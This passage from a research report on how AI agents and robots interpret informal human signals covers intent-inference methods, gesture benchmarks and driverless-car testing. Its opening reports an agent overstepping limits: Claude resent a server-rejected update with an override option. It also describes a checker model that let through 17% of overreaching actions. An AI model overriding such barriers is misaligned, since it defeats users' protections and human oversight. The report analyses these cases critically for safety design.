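Karakun (2026) published a developer's account of two incidents with Claude that supports this view. The developer puts branch protection first among the safeguards because it makes the server refuse direct changes to the main version of the code, whoever sends them. A barrier is still only a signal if the agent can override it. In one incident, the server rejected an update and Claude immediately resent it with an option that overrides the refusal.

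Yet the same developer had left the branches unprotected on purpose, because they belonged to personal projects that nobody else worked on and protecting them hadn't seemed worth the trouble. People will always leave informal limits for reasons like this. Someone in a hurry, or without permission to change the settings, can still rename a folder as a warning. Permissions are also too coarse for many requests. An agent that cleans up disks must be able to delete files, and no general setting can specify which old files somebody still wants.

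Asking a person to approve every command doesn't solve the problem either, because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of them. The agent's "auto mode" instead has a second model check risky commands against what the user said. That model treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction, and doesn't accept "clean up my branches" as permission for a mass deletion. It isn't given the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decisions.

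In Anthropic's tests, the checker wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. It usually recognised that the action was dangerous, but it took a request to tidy a proposed change, such as "clean up the PR", as consent to overwrite the project's history. Even a system built to enforce limits therefore has to interpret informal language, and it makes the same mistake as the agents it supervises. The sample of overreaching actions is small, and Anthropic doesn't recommend the mode as a replacement for careful human review of important systems.

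Written rules can also lower an agent's performance. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that a 278-word rules file cut one coding agent's test score from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the scores of three others barely changed. The experiment provides less evidence about whether the rules restrained the agents, because they seldom tried anything forbidden, with or without the file.

Interpretation and permissions work best together. When a user types "code freeze", the agent, or the software running it, could switch the live database to read-only, tell the user, and let only the user switch it back. The agent then has to interpret the phrase correctly only once, and the restriction stays in place even if compaction removes the conversation that led to it. If the agent has misunderstood, the user can lift the restriction in seconds. The restriction should record the user's name, the reason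 and an expiry date, so that anyone who finds it later can tell whether it still applies.

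## Training agents to infer intent

Developers can't write a rule for every phrase, gesture or object that people might use as a signal, so they have to train agents to interpret unfamiliar ones. For example, a rule that locks a database whenever a user types "code freeze" does nothing when the next user writes "hands off till Monday". Developers can give a model labelled examples, have it learn from how people behave, let it practise with a partner, or have it reason about the plan behind someone's words and actions.

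### Labelled examples

A self-driving car has to detect a traffic cone before it can infer why the cone is there, and developers usually train detection on labelled images. For *ROADWork Dataset*, Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024) collected 7,416 images of roadworks from 18 American cities. They outlined 15 kinds of object, including cones, barriers, workers and police officers, transcribed 360 different sign wordings, and wrote a description of each scene.

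Two general-purpose detectors missed most of these objects. They scored 2.9 and 4.2 out of 100 on average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. A detector trained on ROADWork scored about 30. It also found 411 work zones in another collection of driving images, with 85% precision, while one of the general-purpose detectors found 32, with 52% precision.

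A score of 30 still leaves many errors, and training on one city carried over poorly to others. Ghosh and colleagues trained a detector on one city's images and adapted it to the other cities without labels. That detector scored 5.4 points lower on cones than one trained on every city, and 20.7 points lower on vertical panels, the upright boards that mark the edge of a lane. Nearly all the images show daylight and good weather.

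Recognising objects, such as a worker and a sign, isn't enough to determine whether a car should go. In one ROADWork sequence, a worker holds up a STOP sign and then turns it to SLOW as a truck passes. The experiments on reading a scene's details cover signs but not waving workers or police officers. Researchers test gestures separately, as the next section describes.

More labels would help, but no catalogue can cover signals that people have yet to invent. The Good–Turing estimate from statistics puts the chance that the next example will be of an unrecorded type at roughly the share of examples so far whose type has appeared exactly once. If 600 of the 10,000 makeshift warnings in a collection are one of a kind, about 6% of new warnings will match nothing in it. The estimate assumes that people's habits stay the same, so it is probably too low for signals that people keep inventing.

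Labels also fail for invertible signals, whose meaning can reverse with the situation, such as the removal crew's tape. A model that has learned to label the tape alone can only give the meaning that was more common in its training data. The training examples need to include the situation. The fact that determines the meaning, such as how much furniture the family is keeping, may not appear in the picture.

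### Learning aims from behaviour

Instead of learning what each signal means, an agent can learn what people want and work out from that why they acted as they did. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single formula for this. It treats almost anything a person does as a roughly rational choice from a set of options, even if the person never thought of it as choosing:

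*P*(*c* | *r*) = exp(*β* × *r*(*ψ*(*c*))) / Σ exp(*β* × *r*(*ψ*(*c*′)))

Here *c* is what the person did, and the sum covers every option *c*′ they could have chosen. The grounding *ψ* maps each option to what the robot would do as a result, and *r* is how much the person would value that. A higher *β* means the person picks the best option more reliably. The robot considers several possible values of *r* and uses Bayes' rule to find which ones make the person's choice most likely.

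Suppose a robot carrying plates to the dining room reaches a kitchen floor that a woman has just mopped. She holds up a flat palm, which would make it stop. She could instead have pointed to the hall, which would have sent it the long way round, or done nothing, in which case it would have crossed the floor. The values below are made up, *β* is 1, and the three aims start out equally likely.

| What she wants | Value if the robot stops (palm) | Value if it goes round (pointing) | Value if it crosses (no signal) | Probability after she holds up her palm |
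|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plates moved, but the floor kept clean | 0 | 1 | −2 | 23% |
| The plates kept in the kitchen for now | 1 | −1 | −1 | 69% |
| The plates moved quickly, whatever happens to the floor | −1 | 0 | 1 | 8% |

The formula gives a 26% chance that she would hold up her palm if she cared only about the floor, because pointing to the hall would have suited her better. The chance rises to 79% if she wanted the plates to stay. Her not pointing to the hall is therefore evidence that she wants the plates to stay, so the robot should probably wait instead of looking for another route.

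That conclusion depends on her having had the option of pointing. If she doesn't know that the robot understands pointing, her only options are to hold up her palm or do nothing. The first two aims are then equally likely, at 47% each, and the robot ought to ask her which one is right. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot can't observe which options a person had in mind, and that if it gets them wrong, it may draw the wrong conclusion about what the person wants.

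The robot also needs to know beforehand that a raised palm means "stop". Nobody has settled what a token on a box means, so there is no grounding to put into the formula. The method works best when the effect of an act is plain. For example, if someone switches a robot off in a panic, they evidently preferred that it do nothing more rather than what it was about to do. The robot should then stop and avoid the same mistake next time.

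The formula also applies to language, and Jeon and colleagues show that in this case it is equivalent to the Rational Speech Acts model. For example, a robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by never moving again, but it can infer that the speaker doesn't want this, because someone who did would have told it to stay still.

The formula can combine several acts by multiplying their probabilities, provided that each act is separate evidence. If the woman holds up her palm and then pushes the robot back, the robot learns more than it would from the palm alone. But three identical waves in a row are not separate evidence, because someone who chose the wrong gesture the first time may be repeating it, so a robot that multiplied all three probabilities would become too confident.

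### When people are not teaching

People who know a robot is learning from them may act differently to help it learn. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens if a robot is wrong about whether someone is doing this.

In one example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and watches a woman to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. The two routes are equally short. If grass is allowed and she only wants to reach her destination, she is equally likely to take either route, but if she is also trying to teach the robot, she will walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

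Suppose she takes the pavement, and the robot started with a 50% probability that grass is forbidden. If it assumes she is just walking, that probability rises to 67%. If it assumes she is teaching, the probability rises to 100%, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. A robot that wrongly assumes she is teaching can therefore become certain of a rule that doesn't exist.

Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is at least as bad as the opposite one in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Let *U*(person, robot) be that payoff, with *T* for a person who teaches or a robot that assumes teaching, and *L* for a person who acts normally or a robot that assumes so. Then

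*U*(*T*, *T*) ≥ *U*(*T*, *L*) ≥ *U*(*L*, *L*) ≥ *U*(*L*, *T*)

The four pairings of person and robot can be ranked. The best is a person who teaches with a robot that assumes teaching, because that robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher. A person who teaches with a robot that expects no lesson comes second. This pairing does better than a person acting normally with the same robot, because the person teaches in order to improve on that result. The worst pairing is a person acting normally with a robot that assumes teaching, because the robot that expects no lesson is the best partner for someone acting normally.

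They then tested this on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid where each of three tile colours could be safe or lose them points. Some had played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch them. Each robot had to infer which colours were safe. In both groups, the robot that expected no lesson did at least as well as the robot that expected one, although its lead among those trying to teach was not statistically significant.

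One reason is that people vary. The mathematical model of teaching was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. But this variation explained only part of the difference. They also show that a model that predicts people's actions better can be worse at inferring their aims, so fitting the model more closely to people's behaviour may not help.

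These results come from routes across a grid, and they don't mean that an agent should always ignore the chance that an action is a message. A token on a box, for example, would make no sense except as a message. But if a householder walks round her lawn, a delivery robot should treat this as only weak evidence that she wants people to keep off it. If she catches the robot's attention and then makes an exaggerated detour, it has good reason to infer more from her route.

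### Practice with a partner

Agents can also learn by communicating, with success as the reward. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a model learned to develop shorthand with its partner. The model sees four images and describes one, and a listener guesses which one it described. The same images come up repeatedly, so the two can build on earlier descriptions.

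The researchers first had two models play each other. At each turn, the speaker produced four possible descriptions and the listener made a guess for each. The researchers took the shortest description that led to a correct guess and paired it, as the preferred description, with each one that was longer or had failed. For example, if descriptions of nine, six and five words succeeded and one of three words failed, the five-word description would be preferred in three pairs. Training on many such pairs made the speaker more likely to produce short descriptions that led to correct guesses.

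The trained model then played with human listeners. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while listeners' success rose by about 15%. With abstract shapes, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last round, people also responded faster to its descriptions than to those of models without this training.

Both parts of the reward were necessary. When the researchers rewarded success alone, the model communicated well but its messages grew 7% longer over the game. When they rewarded brevity alone, a simulated listener did little better than chance.

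This approach avoids the expense of collecting new human data. But it trains the model to produce signals, and a delivery robot mostly has to interpret them. Developers could instead reward a model for understanding shorthand from many different speakers. They would also need situations richer than four pictures, in which wrong guesses have consequences.

### Why copies develop private codes

People could understand Vaduguru and colleagues' model partly because it started from ordinary English and mostly shortened its own descriptions. Agents that learn to communicate from scratch by playing only with copies of themselves often develop codes that nobody else can use. Any code that both copies share works equally well in training, whether or not a stranger could guess it.

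*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without conferring, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But if one of them is paired with an agent trained separately, the two will probably choose different levers and score nothing. Players who haven't trained together and have no way to distinguish the nine would do better to choose the tenth, because choosing among the nine at random would score only 0.11 on average.

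The researchers' remedy, other-play, randomly relabels one player's view of the game during training, for example by swapping levers that pay the same. The agent then looks for the strategy *π* that does best on average over all these relabellings *φ*:

*π*\* = argmax E[*J*(*π*¹, *φ*(*π*²))]

Here *J* is the score, and *π*¹ and *π*² are the two players' parts of the strategy. An arbitrary choice such as "the third lever" fails under most relabellings, so the agent learns to choose the lever that scores 0.9.

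Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored an average of 24 out of 25 with those copies, but only 2.5 with agents trained separately by the same method. In one pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second". Shuffling the colours during training raised the average score with unfamiliar partners to 15.3, and to 22.1 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable.

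Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, which had trained by playing with copies of itself. They averaged 15.8 points with the other-play agent and 9.2 with the self-play agent.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues later showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) that other-play can still leave agents with several equally good but incompatible strategies. They added a tie-breaking rule, but concluded that the formal problem it solves doesn't capture what researchers want from coordination with strangers.

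Other-play also has a weakness when signals are improvised. It protects an agent from arbitrary conventions by ignoring labels, but people often coordinate through labels and other things that stand out to them. If one of the nine levers were bright red, two people might both choose it. Marking the banana in the box game seems natural in the same way. An agent can learn what seems natural only from people or from data that people produced.

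Even without extra training, models can invent codes that they understand better than people do. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o invented one-word descriptions of images. It picked the right image from these descriptions 71% of the time, while people did so 43% of the time. With plain-language descriptions, GPT-4o was right 97% of the time and people were right 85% of the time.

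Practice with people can make an agent's code more like one that people would develop together. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had 15 people each develop an artificial language with a language model. Each pair started with made-up words for coloured shapes and changed them as they played. The pairs communicated successfully 66% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Their languages were more like those of two people than those of two models, with shorter and more varied words. The model adapted by seeing earlier words in its prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what training with people would achieve, but it is a good reason to include people in training.

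An agent also has to remember the conventions it develops. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language-model agents different kinds of memory and had them invent codes over 200 rounds. Agents that rewrote a short private notebook after every round coordinated most reliably, with 87% success in the best setting, where chance was 25%. A fixed list of entries worked less well because old entries built up and contradicted newer ones. No people took part, but a household robot that keeps notes on its residents' signals would face the same problem. It should revise those notes instead of only adding to them.

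### Combining actions with ambiguous words

People often leave part of a request unsaid because what they are doing makes it obvious. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built CLIPS, a system that uses both a person's words and their actions to infer what they want. They tested it in a puzzle where a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and a robot can fetch keys or open doors. Each key opens doors of its own colour.

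In one case, the person asks, "Can you pass me the red key?", but there are three red keys. CLIPS imagines that the person has a goal and a plan for both of them to reach it, and that the request is a short summary of part of the plan. For each possible goal, it works out how likely the person's movements would be under that plan. A language model then estimates how likely the words would be as a summary of it. In simplified form,

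*P*(goal | movements, words) ∝ *P*(goal) × *P*(movements | plan) × *P*(words | plan)

Suppose the words have a probability of 0.3 under the plans for the yellow and blue gems and 0.02 under the plan for the red gem. The movements have a probability of 0.5 under the yellow and red plans and 0.1 under the blue one. If all three goals start equally likely, the words alone leave yellow and blue tied at 48%, and the movements alone leave yellow and red tied at 45%. Together they give yellow a probability of 79%, so the robot should probably fetch the key needed to reach the yellow gem.

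CLIPS then chooses the action that minimises the expected effort of reaching the goal. In another puzzle, the person asks for one red key but needs two, and the robot picks up both. When the person asks it to unlock "a red door" and there are two, it opens the one that leads to both of the gems the person might want.

The robot also has to treat its own actions differently from the person's. If it has stood still so far and counts this as part of the person's plan, it may infer that they have a goal that doesn't require its help. CLIPS avoids this by inferring goals only from what the person does and says.

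| Method | Average probability given to the right goal | Precision in choosing how to help |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Words alone | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Actions alone | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 |

These results come from 30 puzzles, and 100 people took part in the comparison. GPT-4V is an old model, so its score doesn't show what current models can do. Comparing CLIPS with partial versions of itself is more informative, since it shows how much the robot gains by using words and actions together.

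CLIPS needs very little training data, only a few examples of how people phrase requests, but its designers have to give it a model of how the world works and a complete list of possible goals. It checks every goal on the list, which becomes impractical as the list grows, and it can't infer a goal that isn't listed. It also can't ask questions, an ability Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested adding next.

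Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, addressed both limits with a system called BALI. The goals it infers don't have to come from a fixed list, and it asks a question only when the answer should be informative enough to justify the interruption. If someone says they want a quick Italian dinner and starts boiling water, the robot infers that pasta is more likely than rice and fetches the pasta. The person confirms the guess by putting the pasta in the pot. BALI made significantly fewer mistakes than the systems they compared it with.

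Another line of work uses the same puzzle but has a language model do the reasoning. In *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (2025), the model has to decide whether an instruction is clear, incomplete, ambiguous, irrelevant or invalid before it helps. The last two categories matter for improvised signals because an agent that assumes every instruction makes sense will assign a meaning to one that doesn't.

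### Training agents not to over-read

Rewarding an agent for guessing what people want can teach it to act on weak evidence. Suppose developers give it 1 point for doing what the person wanted and 0 for anything else, including asking a question. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so the agent will learn to guess rather than ask, however unsure it is.

Developers can correct this by scoring mistakes and questions separately. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's reading is right, *W* the penalty for acting on a wrong one and *k* the cost of asking. A question that leads to the right action then earns 1 − *k*, and acting without asking is better only when

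*p* > 1 − *k* / (1 + *W*)

If *W* is 9 and *k* is 0.1, the agent should act without asking only if it is more than 99% sure. If nobody can answer and leaving things alone scores 0, it should act only if it is more than 90% sure. Setting *k* to zero would cause the opposite problem, because the agent would never have a reason to act without asking. Some of the coding agents described earlier already ask about clear tasks.

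The score should also depend on whether the agent understood what the person meant, because an agent can misread a signal and still succeed by luck. In a simulation, the designers know what the signaller intended, so they can reward a correct reading separately from the outcome. They can also penalise an agent for acting on a misreading, even when the action happens to work.

Training examples need to include many cases where the right response is to do nothing. Along with cones that close a road, a model should see cones stacked on a truck, cones that have rolled into a gutter, people waving at friends, and folders whose names contain a warning that no longer applies. If the same object sometimes requires action and sometimes doesn't, the agent has to use the situation to tell the cases apart.

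Developers could adapt Vaduguru and colleagues' preference pairs for this. At each step, they would sample several responses to a signal and prefer the least intrusive one that gave the person what they wanted. Suppose a robot clearing a hall finds a note reading "not these" on a stack of chairs. It could remove the chairs, move them to a corner, leave them alone, or interrupt a meeting to ask. If the note's writer wanted the chairs left where they were, leaving them alone is best. If the note was about an earlier event and the hall has to be empty by morning, the developers should prefer asking over removing the chairs or leaving them alone.

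This balance matters more when AI companies leave decisions to a model's judgement, as Anthropic often does in its constitution for Claude. But an agent shouldn't learn everything from the people around it. Jeon and colleagues caution that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer worse aims than a designer would have written by hand. They suggest that designers of safety-critical systems such as driverless cars may need to fix some constraints beforehand. A car could then learn from its passengers how gently to brake, but it shouldn't learn to drive through a road closure, however impatient they are.

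## Testing whether an agent has understood

A self-driving car that stops whenever anyone raises a hand will do well on a test of mostly stop signals, even if it doesn't understand any of them. A good test has to expose such shortcuts, and the published gesture tests show how easily a model can score points with them.

### Traffic gestures

For *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) made two sets of videos. Acted Traffic Gestures has eight videos, each one to four seconds long, in which one actor stands against a white wall, a metre or two from the camera, and makes signals such as "stop", "reverse" and "follow" in a natural, unofficial style. The other set has 18 videos, filmed from a car, of police directing traffic during a bike race. It has no annotations, and the researchers scored the models only on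 the acted set.

Researchers tested three models that can run offline, without giving them special training. Each model described short clips in words, and software compared its wording with a reference description. In a separate test, each model chose from nine labels, such as "stop" and "left". For the third measure, a person acted out a description of the "reverse" video, and the researchers calculated how much the person's pose differed from the original.

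| Who interpreted the gesture | Similarity to the reference description | Accuracy with nine labels | F1 score with nine labels | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed drivers | 0.54 | 72% | 0.70 | Not measured |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.49 | 52% | 0.39 | About 400 |
| Qwen2 | 0.44 | 33% | 0.17 | About 600 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.50 | 15% | 0.14 | About 400 |

The F1 score is 1 if a model finds every example of each gesture and never names one wrongly. It shows more clearly than accuracy when a model gives the same answer for most clips. Qwen2 answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 clips and "hail" for the other six. It was right a third of the time but hardly distinguished the gestures. VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail" 53 times.

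The other two measures are less useful. On the researchers' scale, two descriptions with the same meaning score about 0.80, and scores near or below 0.55 count as low accuracy. The drivers' descriptions scored in that low range, so the measure probably depends too much on wording. The pose error comes from a single video, and even the reference description produced an error of about 300.

Bossen and colleagues concluded that no model was "accurate and robust enough to be trustworthy". That is fair for the three models they tested, but a test with one actor and eight videos is weak evidence about gestures in general. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) repeats the warning but relies on the same two datasets, so it isn't independent evidence.

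### The same gesture in different situations

*SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) tests whether models take the situation into account. It combines photographs of six hand gestures with written descriptions of eight situations. The model must name the gesture and choose a response: stop at once, slow down or pay closer attention, call for help, do nothing, or check with a person. For example, an open palm calls for an immediate stop next to a crane moving a load, but for no action in a living room.

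GPT-4o named the gesture correctly 98.4% of the time but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL scored 84.9% and 39.5%. Telling the models in words which gesture it was raised GPT-4o's response score only to 56.2%, and none of the five models gained more than 3.2 percentage points. The models' main difficulty was therefore working out what the gesture called for.

A lookup table that gave each gesture its most common response, whatever the situation, would have scored 62.5%, more than any of the models. This is the table from the start of the report, *m* = *f*(*s*). Overall accuracy on this test is therefore a poor measure of understanding, because many of the gestures call for the same response in most situations.

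Checking with a person was the right response for a quarter of the items. Qwen2.5-VL chose it 16 times in 4,800, and three other models never did. GPT-4o chose it about as often as it should have, but often for the wrong items. It also tended to underreact. In 20.4% of items it recognised the gesture but did not act when it should have, and in 2.9% it acted needlessly.

Kim and colleagues didn't test people on the same items. A small group of researchers decided by consensus which responses were right, and other people might reasonably disagree with some of their decisions. The version of GPT-4o in the study dates from August 2024, so the results don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

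### Implied meaning in language

Researchers have more experience testing implied meaning in text. A user who says "some of these files can go" suggests that others should stay. Philosophers call this suggestion an implicature. She can cancel it without contradicting herself by adding "in fact, all of them can".

Several benchmarks build on these ideas. *DRInQ* (2026) varies the context of implicatures in a controlled way. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) covers recognising and cancelling implicatures, and *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) applies cancellation to agents that follow instructions interactively. *PILAPS* (2026) tests pragmatic inference in two languages.

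Both methods would be useful for improvised signals. Keeping the words fixed while changing the context is the language version of an invertible signal. Cancellation tests whether an agent can give up a guess when the person corrects it. For example, if an agent sees tape on a door and infers that the room is closed, it should drop that idea when the person who put up the tape says it was only holding a poster.

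A model could do well on text and still misread an improvised signal such as tape. Words have literal meanings that a model can reason from, and a written question usually supplies the relevant facts, which an agent at work has to find for itself. Interpreting a request is also only part of the agent's job. Some of the coding agents described earlier broke limits even though their own tests had shown them the problem.

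### TÜV SÜD's review of Waymo

Outside evaluators have also examined a complete driverless car. Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD, a safety testing and certification company, had reviewed its programme for working with police, fire and ambulance crews, which had trained more than 15,000 emergency staff. TÜV SÜD compared the programme with best-practice guidelines from the Society of Automotive Engineers and took part in closed-course tests of how the car recognised officers' instructions and handled active accident scenes.

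TÜV SÜD concluded that the programme was consistent with industry standards, and Waymo says the tests also confirmed the cars' abilities. The announcement is good evidence that Waymo had sensible procedures and that its cars could follow some instructions from officers. It doesn't show how reliably they did so, because it doesn't give the number of trials, the error rate or the gestures involved.

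A test that ends when the car stops could miss the fault behind Waymo's hand-signal recall of November 2026, because a car that stopped and then moved off too soon would still get full marks. According to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on the recall notice, the recall covers cars with software older than an update of 17 September 2026.

The recall doesn't prove that TÜV SÜD made a mistake, because Waymo had changed its software in the meantime and the fault may not have existed in 2024. A pass applies only to the software, scenes and behaviour that the evaluators tested, so they should repeat the test after major updates, vary how long the officer's hand stays up, and sometimes have a van pass in front of the officer.

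In November, Waymo (2025) announced another TÜV SÜD audit, which covered its management of remote assistance. The next month, the San Francisco power cut caused a backlog of requests to remote staff. An audit can confirm that a company has good procedures for handling requests from its cars, but finding out whether those procedures work when cars across a city send requests at once requires a test under that load.

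### Building pairs of scenes

A better test of understanding would use pairs of scenes where the signal is the same but the situation reverses its meaning. Suppose a gardener asks a robot to move seedlings into a greenhouse before a frost. She has put an upturned flowerpot beside one of the five trays, and both she and the robot have seen the greenhouse shelf.

The two scenes differ only in how many trays the shelf can hold. In one, it has room for four, so the pot most likely marks the tray to leave behind. In the other, it has room for only one, so the pot most likely marks the tray to take. An agent passes only if it moves the right trays in both scenes.

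An agent with a fixed rule, such as "a pot means take this one", will get one scene right and the other wrong, so it can't pass the pair. Testers should put the pot beside a different tray each time, so the amount of space alone doesn't reveal the answer. An agent that ignored the pot and guessed at random which tray was the odd one out would pass about one pair in 25 (1/5 × 1/5).

The signals also need to be new to the agent. Testers could ask people who have never worked on the agent to convey a message using whatever is in the room. They should keep these signals private and use each one only once, because a published test can end up in a later model's training data. Some of the signals will still resemble familiar ones. To find these, testers can show a model each signal without its situation and discard any test the model often passes anyway.

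Some test scenes should contain no signal, because a test made up entirely of signals would not reveal false alarms. The wind might have knocked over a flowerpot, or someone might have stacked pots beside every tray. Bossen and colleagues describe a picture of a girl walking past a car with her arms at her sides. ChatGPT-4o described her as raising an arm to wave or point.

A test with too many signals makes an agent look better than it is. If half the scenes contained signals, 95% of the alarms from the detector described earlier would be correct. Bossen and colleagues cite a finding that pedestrians communicate explicitly in 2.7% of road crossings. At that rate, only about 35% of the alarms would be correct. Testers should therefore report both error rates and calculate the share of correct alarms for the place where the agent will work.

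### Scoring one pair

Testers should score each of the four judgements separately. Suppose the robot in the greenhouse example explains the signal correctly in both scenes. When there is room for four trays, it writes "the pot marks the tray to leave outside", but then loads the four trays nearest the door, including the marked one. When there is room for only one, it rightly takes the marked tray.

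| Judgement | What counts as right | Room for four trays | Room for one tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Treats the pot as something the gardener placed for the robot | 1 | 1 |
| Reading | Room for four: "leave this tray". Room for one: "take this tray" | 1 | 1 |
| Authority | Accepts that the gardener can choose which trays to move | 1 | 1 |
| Action | Room for four: moves the other four trays. Room for one: moves only the marked tray | 0 | 1 |

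The robot gets seven marks out of eight, but it left the wrong tray out in the frost, so it fails the most important test, which is acting correctly in both scenes. The other marks help explain why. A robot that always took the marked tray would get the same two marks for action, but it would misread the pot when there was room for four. That robot would need to learn to interpret the signal, whereas this one needs to follow its own interpretation when it plans which trays to move.

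Waymo's school-bus fault would produce a similar scoring sheet, with a mark for noticing but none for action.

Marking interpretation and response separately also shows when an agent responds correctly despite misreading a gesture. In Kim and colleagues' test, the model Phi-3.5-Vision chose the right response for 32.4% of items, but it had misidentified the gesture in about 40% of those cases.

It is hard to find out what an agent noticed without giving it a hint. If a tester asks what the flowerpot means, the agent learns that the pot matters. Testers should first let the agent do the job undisturbed and record what it does. They can then restart a copy from the same point and ask it an open question, such as "What here affects which trays you'll move?", before asking about the pot.

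The copy may not give the real reason for the first agent's action. Testers can check by telling the agent what the signal means and having it repeat the job. If it still takes the marked tray, the error comes after it interprets the signal. Kim and colleagues did something similar by telling the models which gesture they were looking at.

The authority mark needs separate scenes, because the gardener clearly has authority in both of these. In another version, a visitor who wants the seedlings for herself could place the pot. The robot should interpret the pot the same way but check with the gardener before acting on it.

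### Testing people on the same scenes

People disagree about what improvised signals mean, so an agent's score on a test is hard to interpret without people's scores on the same test. In the box game, strangers often misread each other's tokens, so an agent that scored 60% on a similar test might be doing better than most people.

Tests that compare people with agents should give both the same information. In Bossen and colleagues' study, the drivers knew the whole video and its title, while each model saw only eight frames at a time. One driver still described the "reverse" gesture as a signal to stop or slow down, so the models may have made a similar mistake partly because the gesture was unclear.

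The correct reading is still what the signaller intended, even if most people miss it. But people's answers show how much of a failure is the agent's fault. If 95 out of 100 people understand the flowerpot and the agent doesn't, the agent needs work. If people split evenly, the signal is unclear, and the agent should usually ask. Testers can check whether the agent asks more often about scenes that people disagree on.

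Estimating what share of people choose a given reading requires a reasonable number of participants. If 14 out of 20 people choose the same reading, the true share could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 79%. The participants should include people who meet such signals in their work, such as gardeners in this example, and newcomers who don't know the local habits.

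### How many trials are enough

A dangerous mistake may be too rare to appear in a small test. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting the probability of no failures in *n* trials equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, where *p* is the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total for the same claim.

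The difference between a 1% failure rate and a rate of 1 in 10,000 matters for a large fleet. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars met an officer directing traffic once a week, a frequency invented for illustration, the first rate would mean about 2,300 failures a year and the second about 23. But if each staged trial took ten minutes, one crew would need 625 eight-hour days to run 30,000 of them.

The formula also assumes that testers run the test only once. Suppose developers try ten versions of an agent, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and release one that completes 300 trials without a failure. The chance that at least one version will do this by luck is about 40%. The developers should retest the chosen version on new scenes.

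**Staged trials are seldom independent.** A test crew may repeat the same scene many times with the same officer, the same junction and the same software. If the car handles the scene once, it will probably handle it again, so each repeat adds little information. A rough formula for the equivalent number of independent trials is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of trials of each scene and *ρ* is how strongly their results go together, from 0 to 1. With 300 trials made up of 10 scenes repeated 30 times each, and *ρ* at 0.5, the crew has the equivalent of about 19 independent trials. If the car never fails, they can say only that the failure rate is below about 15%.

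Kim and colleagues allowed for this problem. Their 4,800 items cover only 48 combinations of gesture and situation, with 100 photographs of each. If they had treated every item as independent, the range for GPT-4o's response score would have been about 52% to 55%. They treated each combination as a unit, which gave a range of 40% to 66%.

Staged trials are also seldom representative, because testers can stage only the situations they think of and tend to use actors who face the car and signal clearly in good weather. Suppose a car never fails in situations like the staged ones, which make up 95% of what it will meet, but fails in 20% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then 1%, however many staged trials it passes.

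Simulation makes it easy to run 30,000 trials, but simulated people behave only as their designers expect. Testers could estimate the failure rate using scenes drawn at random from recordings of ordinary driving, and look for faults using unusual staged scenes. They shouldn't combine the two scores, because the faults they look for will be more common in the staged scenes than on the road.

### Monitoring after release

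Hogan expects robotaxis to improve "recall by recall" as they meet situations that nobody prepared them for. Testers could stage some of his examples beforehand, such as a car losing sight of the person directing traffic. But people will always invent signals that no tester thought of, so developers also need to look for mistakes once an agent is in use.

Companies should log mistakes according to what the agent did, whether or not anyone got hurt. In its school-bus investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo to report every known or alleged case of one of its cars passing a bus while children were getting on or off. A company that logged only crashes would have no record of the cases in which the car hit nothing.

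Many near misses show up in how people react to the agent:

| Event to log | What it may mean |
|---|---|
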